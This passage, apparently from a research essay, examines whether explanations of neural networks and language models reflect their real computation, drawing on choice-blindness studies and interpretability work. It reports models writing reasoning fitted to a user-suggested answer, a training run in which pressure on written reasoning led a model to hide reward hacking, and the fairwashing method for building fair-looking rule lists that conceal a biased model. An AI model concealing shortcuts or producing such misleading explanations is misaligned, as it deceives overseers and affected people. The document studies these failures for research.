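Philosophers have long worried that such definitions are too loose. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements almost any computation. In Searle's example, the wall behind him runs a word processor because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the right structure. David Chalmers replied that an implementation must have separate parts with the right causal relations, including those that determine what would happen in other circumstances. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that such requirements, which many people assumed would solve the problem, do not solve it if the mapping is unrestricted, because the alignments in the theorem give the right result under every interchange intervention.

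Even a simple translation can be too generous. Take Geiger and colleagues' second equality circuit, with its unused variable D₁ for the first pair, and call the variable that works out the answer from all four inputs D₂. Now define

B₁ = D₁,  B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0.

B₂ then records whether the second pair is equal, and one can recover D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair first. But setting B₁ to 1 requires fixing D₁ at 1 and also rewiring D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair, which an engineer would call building a different circuit.

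Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of allowed translations, such as rotations. The claim that network B implements the ontology's definition of type B is incomplete until someone states which translations are allowed.

They also give a reason for sometimes preferring an account that fits less well. They adopt three conditions for saying that something inside a system represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can be wrong. Suppose network B mistakes one unusual background for freight. An account with the variable "freight, or that background" would fit perfectly, but under that account the network would have made no mistake. An account with the variable "freight" would fit slightly less well, but it would let us describe the error and perhaps correct it.

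### Prediction and control

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network, and they set aside the question of which account is true. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two accounts of network B gave the same answer to every question anyone had about it, choosing between them would hardly matter.

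*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this view more exact. A researcher first specifies which questions q an explanation should answer and how often each comes up, which kinds of explanation e are allowed, and how to measure the error D between an explanation's answer and the true one. The quantity to minimise is the expected error,

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer of e to q)].

If the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and each answer is either right or wrong, then 1 − L(e) is the interchange intervention accuracy. People with different purposes may choose different questions, but once they have chosen, how well an explanation does on them is a fact about the network.

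A pragmatist still has to be careful about what "control" means. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations misrepresent the mechanism if they rest on interventions that open hidden pathways. Wu and colleagues replied in part that such explanations still allow prediction and control. In the earlier example of such a pathway, setting one unit turns the output to yes, which is useful to someone who only wants to steer the network by changing its activations. But someone who expects the output to change when freight appears in a drawing will be wrong.

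The pragmatic view therefore deals well with accounts that agree in every case, but less well with accounts that have agreed only in the cases tested so far. The engineer who wants to know what network B will do with an unfamiliar train needs an account that holds beyond the tested cases, and to that extent she wants the same thing as the realist.

### Networks without human concepts

There may also be no mechanism in terms of wagons to find. In the 1980s Paul Smolensky argued that neural networks process information below the level of concepts, in patterns spread over many units that have no meaning individually. On this view, rules about concepts describe the processing only approximately, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Network B might add up graded evidence from circles, squares and the lengths of lines, without any step at which "passenger train" becomes true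 or false. The ontology's axioms would then give the right answer for clear drawings and fail for borderline ones.

The opposite assumption is that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and argue that their field cannot succeed unless it is true.

Some evidence suggests that networks have a structure of roughly this kind. In 2023 Mingjie Li and Quanshi Zhang examined combinations of input variables that affect a network's output only when all of them are present. They found that well-trained networks usually encode a small number of such combinations, many of which transfer between inputs. However, a combination of image patches is not yet a concept like "freight wagon", and Li and Zhang say the combinations only partly match human intuition.

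Sutter and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible map can find human concepts even in a random network, so finding them that way is no evidence against Smolensky. A restricted method is a fairer test because it can fail to find them. If even the best account in terms of human concepts wrongly predicts the effects of many interventions, that account is misspecified and the sceptic has a good case.

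Network A passed a test of this sort in the concept injection experiments. But the trains favour an optimistic conclusion, because the researchers used the same concepts to define the types of train. Nobody has written axioms that define a Rhodesian ridgeback, so the concepts a network uses to recognise one may well have no names.

### Simple maps and unfamiliar cases

The obvious response to the alignment theorem is to forbid the maps it depends on. A rotation, for example, has far too little freedom to store an answer for every combination of inputs. In the task with two names, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the language model's own progress and came close to 100% only at the end of training, as it should if the method detects something the model has learned. The most complex maps scored nearly 100% throughout training.

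We lack an independent reason to believe that networks encode concepts linearly. Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence can store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and its position in the pattern's size, and no linear map can separate the two. But Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable encoded non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task.

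Restricting the maps also does not solve the XOR problem. Not every algorithm will then fit every network, but several may still fit the same one.

The other response is to test an alignment on unfamiliar cases. The map in the proof is in effect a lookup table, with no useful entry for a drawing not on the list. Sutter and colleagues found a similar weakness in practice. Their learned maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when all the names were new. An ordinary test set would have missed this. For the trains, one could learn an alignment from drawings with up to three wagons and test it on drawings with four, or leave one kind of background out of the training data and test on that.

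This seems the more promising requirement, because it does not depend on knowing how networks encode concepts. It also lets the pragmatist and the realist run the same experiment. But it cannot guarantee that only one account will pass. In the network with two redundant units, the explanations that mention only A or only B would pass the usual test on any number of new inputs, and only further interventions could exclude them. If several accounts survive every test researchers can think of, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. For i2, that could mean reporting both the passenger route and the freight route, along with the interventions that failed to distinguish them.

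## Evidence from people and language models that give their own reasons

Unlike network B, which cannot be asked why it output yes for a drawing, people and language models answer questions about their choices. They answer in ordinary concepts, so researchers can compare the stated reason with independent evidence of what produced the choice. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite likened their justifications to the way people rationalize, so researchers can also use the evidence on people to test that comparison.

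### Shoppers, essay writers and a lecturer's accent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people could not report what had influenced them. In one, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, and the writers' opinions shifted towards the essays' position, as usually happens under the conditions they used. The experimenters then asked what each person's opinion had been a week earlier. Participants who had changed their minds reported their new opinion as their old one, while a control group remembered its old opinions accurately.

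*What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts the best-known example, in which researchers in a shopping mall asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason. The direction of the effect varies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists later experiments, with items such as pens, chairs and pictures, in which people favoured the middle. The shoppers' reasons still do not explain their preference, since identical stockings do not differ in quality.

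Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason do not observe their own mental processes but apply a general theory about what usually causes such a response. They might say they liked a pair of stockings for its softness even if the real cause was its position on the right, which does not seem a plausible reason. Their reports are therefore accurate only when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. An ontology has the same weakness, since no justification can mention the length of a train even if network C uses it as a shortcut for type C.

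In another experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed people one of two videotaped interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. People who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. A viewer who said "I dislike him because of his accent" would be reversing cause and effect.

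### Explaining a choice they had not made

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that such studies compare individual reports with effects that appear only across a group. If position swayed three shoppers in ten, the other seven were right not to mention it, and researchers cannot tell from the data which shoppers were swayed. In their critique of explanations for language models, Šekrst and Geld reply to this objection that they need only the weaker claim that a coherent report may be inaccurate.

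A better test requires a record of what each person chose. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They contributed a procedure they called choice blindness, which they had introduced a year earlier.

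*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises that experiment, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then usually handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to give them the rejected one instead. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still unnoticed after the experiment.

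The participants still explained their choice. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. Others cited features missing from the photograph in their hand, perhaps because they were remembering the face they had actually preferred. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, comparisons found no significant difference between swapped and unswapped trials in how certain, specific, emotional or complex the reasons were.

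Later studies have replicated the effect. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerised version in Singapore in which participants typed their reasons and detected 16.9% of the swaps at the time, compared with 13% in the original. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* cites replications with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. As its title states, poor memory alone does not produce the effect.

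These experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made, but not that people invent their reasons for ordinary choices. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2021 brain-computer interface study by Rebouillat and colleagues, which found that participants' reports drew on both internal evidence about the decision and the feedback they received. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

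The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished between people reporting what they are attending to during a task and explaining why they did something, which requires further inference. Fox and colleagues' 2011 analysis of 94 studies fits this distinction. Thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy, whereas describing or explaining their thinking was associated with changes in performance. A chess player who says "now I'm looking at the bishop" therefore gives a more reliable report of her thinking than one who explains afterwards why she moved it.

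### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A person's report comes from the same brain that made the choice, whereas an ontology reasoner is a separate program from the network and receives only the concept readings, the axioms and the output. The closest human parallel may be a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. Šekrst and Geld retell the case from Gazzaniga and LeDoux. The hemisphere that controls speech saw a chicken claw, and the other saw a snow scene. The patient's left hand chose a picture of a shovel, which goes with the snow. Asked why, the patient said that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking hemisphere had seen the claw and the hand's choice, and it connected the two.

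The reasoner is better informed than that hemisphere, because its premises come from the network's activations. It is also harder to fool than the participants with the photographs. Suppose network B outputs no for a short train with a single freight wagon, and someone tells the reasoner that the output was yes. Correct readings do not entail that this train is of type B, so the reasoner finds no justification. The axioms settle what makes a train type B, but nothing comparable settles what makes a face attractive. (Adding whatever observations the output requires, the untested repair that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest, would remove this protection.)

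If someone replaced network B with another network that produced the same output and the same readings by a different computation, the justification would be identical. The reasoner therefore has less evidence than a person, who has at least some internal evidence about the decision. It is fair to call the justification a "rationalization", meaning an argument that fits the choice, but we cannot infer from the human experiments how often such arguments match a network's mechanism.

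### Adding 36 and 59

Language models are closer to the human case because the same network produces the answer and the explanation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared the two in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. To find out how, they used a more readable replacement network, trained to imitate the model, and traced which of its features contributed to the answer. Two paths ran in parallel:

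- an approximate path, in which something near 36 plus something near 60 gives something near 92;
- a last-digit path, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

That explanation correctly derives 95 using familiar concepts, and most readers would accept it. But the paths the researchers traced contain no carrying. The researchers explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, which it did by imitating explanations in its training text. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who also rely on a common theory of how such things happen.

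Carrying might still be a true description of the model's computation at a more abstract level. One of the researchers' interventions comes close to testing this. In a journal citation, the same last-digit features helped the model predict the year 1995 from a volume number ending in 6 and a starting year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This confirms that the features supply the last digit, but it does not count against carrying, because 9 + 9 is 18, which also carries a 1.

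A more telling experiment on 36 + 59 would swap in the features for two numbers ending in 1. If the model carries, it should then answer 82, since 1 + 1 carries nothing and the tens add up to 8. If it uses the parallel paths, it should answer 92, the number ending in 2 that is nearest to the approximate sum. Until someone runs this experiment, the case against carrying depends on the traced paths, which belong to the replacement network. Šekrst and Geld point out that such paths describe the original model only to the extent that the replacement is faithful to it, although the effects of interventions are measured in the original.

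Other models also seem to add in ways that aren't taught at school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices.

### When the stated reason matches

A case in the same Anthropic study supports the opposite conclusion. It involves preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy and the kind of concept an ontology might contain. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and had the model name one further symptom to ask about. The model chose visual disturbances and explained that the symptoms suggested preeclampsia.

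The question did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed these features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite. Decreased appetite is a symptom of bile system disorders, the other diagnosis for which the model had active features. So the concept in the stated reason was also a cause of the answer. The researchers chose this textbook case as an illustration, so it does not show how common such matches are.

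The same model can give faithful and unfaithful reasons in very similar tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its steps for two arithmetic problems after a user had suggested a final answer to each, and researchers traced the computation behind those steps. One problem required the square root of 0.64, which the trace showed the model computing. The other required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model cannot work out that cosine directly. The user had suggested 4 as the result. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the trace showed that it had obtained this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the written steps for the cosine changed to fit it, while those for the square root still gave the correct value.

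Unlike an ontology derivation, written reasoning can also help cause the answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece, including any reasoning written before the answer, becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers have tested this effect by cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors. Šekrst and Geld report that the answer often stays the same. A 2024 study by Paul and colleagues concluded that the effect of the written steps depends on the task.

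### Shortcuts that drop out of the text

Written reasoning can also leave out something that affected the answer. A common test is to put a biased hint in the question. Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, both cited by Šekrst and Geld, found that models may follow such a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Figures for a related omission appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Google analysed a training run in which the training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts in question are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Over the course of training:

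| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Google attributes the drop in shortcut-related words to the pressure on the reasoning, because their frequency stayed about the same in a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible.

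The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so its percentages can't be generalized to other models. But the direction of the effect is relevant to any explanation that people improve by judging how it looks. A model that loses reward for mentioning a shortcut can avoid the loss by leaving the shortcut out of its explanation. The researchers could detect these omissions only because the solutions contained evidence of the shortcuts, much as the experimenters with the photographs knew which face each participant had chosen.

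### Comparing what causes an answer with what causes its explanation

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, looked for a measure of faithfulness that uses a model's activations. Their method, activation patching, is closely related to the interchange interventions described earlier:

1. Run the model on a question and record its activations.
2. Replace a few words so that the correct answer changes, and run the model again.
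3. During this second run, copy in the recorded activations at one word position and one layer, and measure how far the probability of the original answer recovers.
4. Repeat for the other positions and layers. The results form a table of effects, Cₐ.
5. Do the same with the model's explanation in place of its answer, to obtain a table Cₑ.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, which is 1 if the effects have the same proportions. With three positions in one layer, effects of (0.6, 0.2, 0) on the answer and (0.3, 0.1, 0) on the explanation give a score of 1. If the effects on the explanation were (0, 0.1, 0.3), the score would be 0.1.

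Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of the language model Gemma 2 on three tasks, with 100 questions each. The smallest version without chat training scored 0.13, 0.08 and −0.06. The largest with chat training scored 0.37, 0.39 and 0.51. If the score measures faithfulness, it is reasonable to conclude that chat training makes explanations more faithful, but one of their examples casts doubt on whether it does measure faithfulness. The question was whether a sentence about two girls in a room with blue curtains implies that they are in a room with red curtains. The model correctly answered no, and explained that the sentence gave no information about the colour of the curtains. This explanation scored 0.74 even though it is plainly false.

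This can happen because the method compares where the answer and the explanation come from, without checking what the explanation claims. If both depend on the word "blue" in the same layers, the score is high even when the explanation misrepresents the role of that word. A low score may be more informative, because it suggests that the answer and the explanation have different sources.

The scores also rose with plausibility. GPT-4o, another language model, graded the explanations on six statements, including that the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making. It had no access to the model's activations, so it could only judge whether the explanation sounded accurate. Yeo and colleagues advise caution about the correlation because they had so few models.

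Different measures can also rank the same models differently. On commonsense questions, an older test based on the importance of input words ranked the largest chat model last of the six, with a score of 0.15, while activation patching ranked it second, with 0.37. Later research has therefore studied the measures themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for examining how reliable existing measures are for written reasoning, and two methods for generating explanations meant to follow the model's prediction process more closely.

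### Turning activations into English

A natural language autoencoder avoids asking the model for its reasons and puts its activations into words instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026, and Šekrst and Geld describe it in detail. It uses two adapted copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, takes a pattern of activations h from one layer and produces a few short phrases. The second, the reconstructor, takes only these phrases and produces a pattern ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer for phrases from which the reconstructor can recover h. The measure of success is

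1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over many patterns and h̄ is the average pattern. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always returning h̄. For three Claude models it was about 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English. The phrases stay readable because the verbalizer is first trained on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, and a penalty keeps it close to their style.

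To explain their objection, Šekrst and Geld give the example of a verbalizer that describes a state as active on apologetic words such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing a gentler way to deliver bad news. The first half of the description identifies the state, and may be enough for the reconstructor to work from. The second half makes a claim about what the state does. If someone replaced that claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed pattern, regardless of whether the new claim was true.

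A justification for a train has the same two parts. The mapping network's accuracy supports the reading "long train", but not the claim that this information led network B to output yes.

Some evidence on the objection comes from the original study, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual statements about the input text from the phrases. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false statements harmed it more when they were related to the text. Šekrst and Geld infer that the score rewards closeness to the truth rather than truth itself. The trends were noisy, and none of the deleted statements concerned the model's processing, so the experiment did not test their main example. But the rate of invented details stayed flat during training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score pushes the verbalizer towards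 accuracy.

The method has nevertheless led to discoveries. Its phrases suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, and the researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another case, when the model was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the phrases mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the phrases, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended on "mouse" about half the time.

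Here a concept named in the description passed an intervention test, which is much stronger evidence than a reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld accept such results and propose making these tests routine. Researchers would edit the part of a description about what a state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support that part of the description. If it changes, they can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and check whether the description correctly predicts the effect.

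The check works best for claims with a distinctive consequence, such as the last word of a line. It is harder to apply to the claim that a model believes someone is testing it, which is one of the main things the method's developers want to detect. They found a state that differed between tests and ordinary use and changed as expected when they made test prompts more realistic. But a state that only tracked artificial wording would change in the same way. The experimenters in the photograph study knew which face each person had chosen, but nobody has a comparable record of what a language model believes.

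## Evidence on what readers do with a plausible justification

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote that a meaningful and plausible account is "often enough", but they did not say what it is enough for. Their introduction names three benefits of explanations: users trust a system more, act on its output more often, and can better assess when it is right or wrong. An explanation can bring about the first two without being true. The third is harder to achieve this way, because an explanation that raised trust in every output equally would not help users tell right outputs from wrong ones.

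*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1984) lists similar uses for explanations in medical advice programs. Explanations let developers examine the program's reasoning when errors arise, assure users that the reasoning is logical, persuade them to accept unexpected advice, and teach them about subjects they know less well.

### Explaining a conclusion by another route

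Wallis and Shortliffe were writing about expert systems, which reason with rules and can record every rule they apply. These records were of limited use to readers. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998) report in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that in early systems such as MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, paraphrasing the program's chain of reasoning did not make it easy to understand. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, concluded that a good explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning substantially and add further knowledge.

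Their approach, Rex, left the expert system unchanged. After the system reached a conclusion, a separate process used its own knowledge of the subject to build a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes this "line of explanation" from the program's line of reasoning. If the program's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation can substitute a simpler one.

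Wick mainly argues that human experts do the same. They forget many details of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. But the people who explained choices they had never made show that it is also risky.

Barzilay and colleagues object that Rex has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. But repetition can help to check a conclusion, as when a second accountant adds up the same column of figures. Wick expected that trying to justify a rule a system had learned from experience might reveal exceptions that the learning had missed. However, a second accountant who has seen the first one's total may be biased towards it, and a reconstruction has the same problem because it starts from the conclusion it has to reach. The ontology reasoner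 is partly protected from this bias because it cannot derive an output that the concept readings and axioms do not entail.

Rex is the clearest precedent for justifying a network's output by a separate argument. Wick and Thompson complained that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it, so they offered users a separate explanation. The important difference is that the engineers could still read the record of the system's reasoning, while nobody has a readable record of how network B classified a train.

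### Deciding whether to accept a prediction

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite cite Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, as evidence that explanations help people assess when a system is right. Biran and McKeown's program writes short texts about the predictions of linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. For feature i with weight θᵢ, it compares two quantities:

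effect = θᵢ × (the feature's value in this case)

importance = θᵢ × (the feature's average value in training examples of the predicted class)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2, an average value of 1.5 and a value of 0.1 in this case. Its importance is 3, but its effect is only 0.2. The program labels this "missing evidence", because the model made its prediction without the support that the feature usually gives. A large effect from a feature of low importance is "exceptional evidence". Either might make a reader doubt the prediction.

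The researchers tested these texts with a model that predicted whether a company's share price would rise over the next ten business days. The model had been right 58.5% of the time in an earlier test. They recruited 33 people with no special investment experience and showed them predictions for 487 anonymised stocks. Each prediction appeared either alone or with a chart of the main features' effects, the text, or both. The participants then decided whether to buy the stock.

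| | Prediction only | With chart | With text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 23.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Average return | 1.71% | 2.10% | 2.79% | 2.42% |
| Decisions that agreed with the model | 85.2% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| Participants said the information helped | 45.8% | 78.4% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

When people saw a justification, they made more correct decisions and agreed with the model slightly less often. The justifications therefore seem to have given them reasons to reject some predictions rather than just reassuring them.

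The numbers need some caution, however. In every condition, fewer than a third of decisions were correct, although there were only two options. Together with the study's other accuracy measures, these figures imply that about 79% of the stocks rose, so buying them all would have been far more accurate. The figures are also inconsistent. People who saw only the prediction bought at most 27% of the stocks, while the model predicted a rise for about half, so they could have agreed with it at most about 77% of the time, but the reported figure is 85.2%.

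The study also did not test plausibility alone, because its texts described contributions calculated from the model's own weights, and these are exact for a linear model. A derivation about long trains and freight trains contains no such calculation, so the result does not apply to it.

### Explanations that people understand or prefer

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) report in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* that using an ontology to build decision trees made them significantly more understandable, with little loss of fidelity. The trees, which are flowcharts of questions, were fitted to the outputs of neural networks. An older program, Trepan, builds such trees from the data and the network's outputs. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, also uses an ontology and prefers questions about more general concepts. They measured how quickly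 and correctly people answered questions about the trees, how confident people were, how easy they found the trees, and how similar their free-text answers were.

This is good evidence about reading trees. But someone could answer every question about a tree correctly and still be wrong about the network, because the tree only imitates the network's outputs.

Preferences are even less informative about mechanisms, as two sets of results in Barua's *Concept Induction Using LLMs* (2024) illustrate. In the first, 300 people looked at 45 pairs of image sets, such as bathrooms and parks, and chose which of two explanations more accurately described how the sets differed. The explanations came from people, GPT-4, and a concept-induction program that searches an ontology.

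| Comparison | Preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| People or concept induction | People | 83% |
| People or GPT-4 | People | 69% |
| GPT-4 or concept induction | GPT-4 | 63% |

Dalal and colleagues also checked the unit labels on new pictures. They confirmed 19 distinct labels from concept induction and 14 from GPT-4, although readers had preferred GPT-4's. The comparison was slightly uneven because GPT-4 received fewer negative examples and the researchers picked one of its three suggestions for each unit at random. The readers had also judged descriptions of pictures, not of a network. Still, Barua had anticipated such a trade-off, in which concepts that make sense to people may not describe what a unit responds to.

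### Explanations that accompany bad advice

An important test of an explanation, for someone deciding whether to follow advice, is how it affects their decision when the advice is wrong. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model, and explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

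The last finding is a problem for symbolic justifications, because a reasoner that starts from consistent premises never produces a derivation that contradicts itself. Its readers therefore lose one of the cues that helped people in this experiment. If network B misclassifies a short train as a type B train and a mapping network also gets its length wrong, the resulting argument will still be valid. The reader has to notice that a premise is false, which is easy with a drawing of a train but may be hard with a medical scan.

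### Respectable rules for a biased model

People can also design explanations to mislead. In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They generated explanations that omitted both and cited features people consider legitimate, such as previous failures to appear in court. These explanations still predicted most of the model's outputs, because a combination of other features can often substitute for race and gender. People familiar with bail decisions were much more willing to trust the model after reading such an explanation than after reading one that revealed its use of race and gender.

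Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues had automated a related deception in 2019 and called it fairwashing: giving people the false impression that a model respects an ethical value. Their method searches for a rule list, a series of if-then rules of which the first that applies decides the case. It treats the unfair model's outputs as the answers to imitate and gives each candidate list a score, where lower is better:

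score = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is 1 minus fidelity, and unfairness can be measured as the gap between two groups' approval rates. β and λ set the weights given to fairness and brevity, respectively. The program lists many good candidates, and the deceiver picks one that looks fair and has high fidelity.

Here is an invented example. A lender's model approves 400 of 800 applicants in group A and 50 of 200 in group B. Two rule lists of equal length imitate it:

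| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | |
| List 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| List 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.05 |

If β is 0, only disagreement counts, and the search selects list 1. If β is 0.5, list 1 scores 0.135 and list 2 scores 0.025, leaving aside the length penalty, which is the same for both. The search then selects list 2, which makes the lender look entirely even-handed and has a fidelity of 95%.

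The deception does not show in that fidelity because all the errors fall on the smaller group. List 2 describes the model correctly for everyone in group A but wrongly for 50 of the 200 people in group B. In general, if the smaller group is a share p of all applicants, a list that disagrees with the model on a share d of all applicants can understate the gap by up to d/p. Here d/p is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which is the entire gap.

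An auditor with access to the model's outputs could calculate fidelity separately for each group, or just compare the approval rates, but an applicant who receives only the rules and an overall fidelity score can't do either.

An ontology can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If a lender's ontology contains only permitted grounds for refusing a loan, such as low income and recent defaults, only those grounds can appear in a justification, whatever the model based its decision on. The more closely the ontology matches the law, the more respectable the justifications will look.

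### What it has to be enough for

To check an answer, a reader needs premises that are true and that they can inspect. Someone who doubts that a train is of type B can look at the drawing, confirm that it is long and carries freight, and accept the output without knowing anything about network B. Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, not by spelling out the system's reasoning. This is the strongest defence of plausible justifications, but it assumes that the method will usually fail to produce a convincing argument for a wrong output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite have not tested that assumption on false alarms.

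**Teaching a domain** depends even less on the network. A student who learns from a justification that long freight trains are of type B has learned a fact about the trains that would be true even without the network.

**Contesting a decision** is more complicated. Suppose a network refuses the hospital-visit benefit, and the justification is that the applicant lives too far away. If that is false, she can show an official the correct distance, and the official can overturn the refusal. But rerunning the network with the correct distance may not change the result, because Bench-Capon's networks had not properly learned the distance condition. If she suspects discrimination, a justification based on the official rules will not reveal it.

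To contest a decision properly, a person needs to know which facts made a difference to it, and an explanation can omit them even if it accurately reports one step of the computation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second classifies the text from those words alone. In an invented film review, the first component could decide from the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed". The explanation would correctly report that the second component used "disappointed", but a reader who wanted to object to the role of "Iran" would not know about it. Jacovi and Goldberg also trained a classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one such system, it predicted the decisions on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The selection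 can therefore carry information that readers would not think to look for, although the result does not prove that the second component used it.

**Finding a defect** requires an explanation that can include concepts that should not affect the network's output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite hope to use their method to search for biases that networks have learned. The mapping networks could help, as they did with train length in network C, but the justifications cannot, because they leave such concepts out.

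**Predicting behaviour in new conditions** is the most demanding use, because the account must be faithful even in cases where nobody has tested it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) considers it crucial in biomedicine that an explanation accurately portrays how the model decides, and treats plausibility as important but dispensable. The paper also describes a classifier that learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. A justification that cited the dog's pointed ears and thick fur would be true of the dog and would help a child learn the breed, but it would lead an engineer to expect the classifier to recognise a husky on a beach, where there is no snow.
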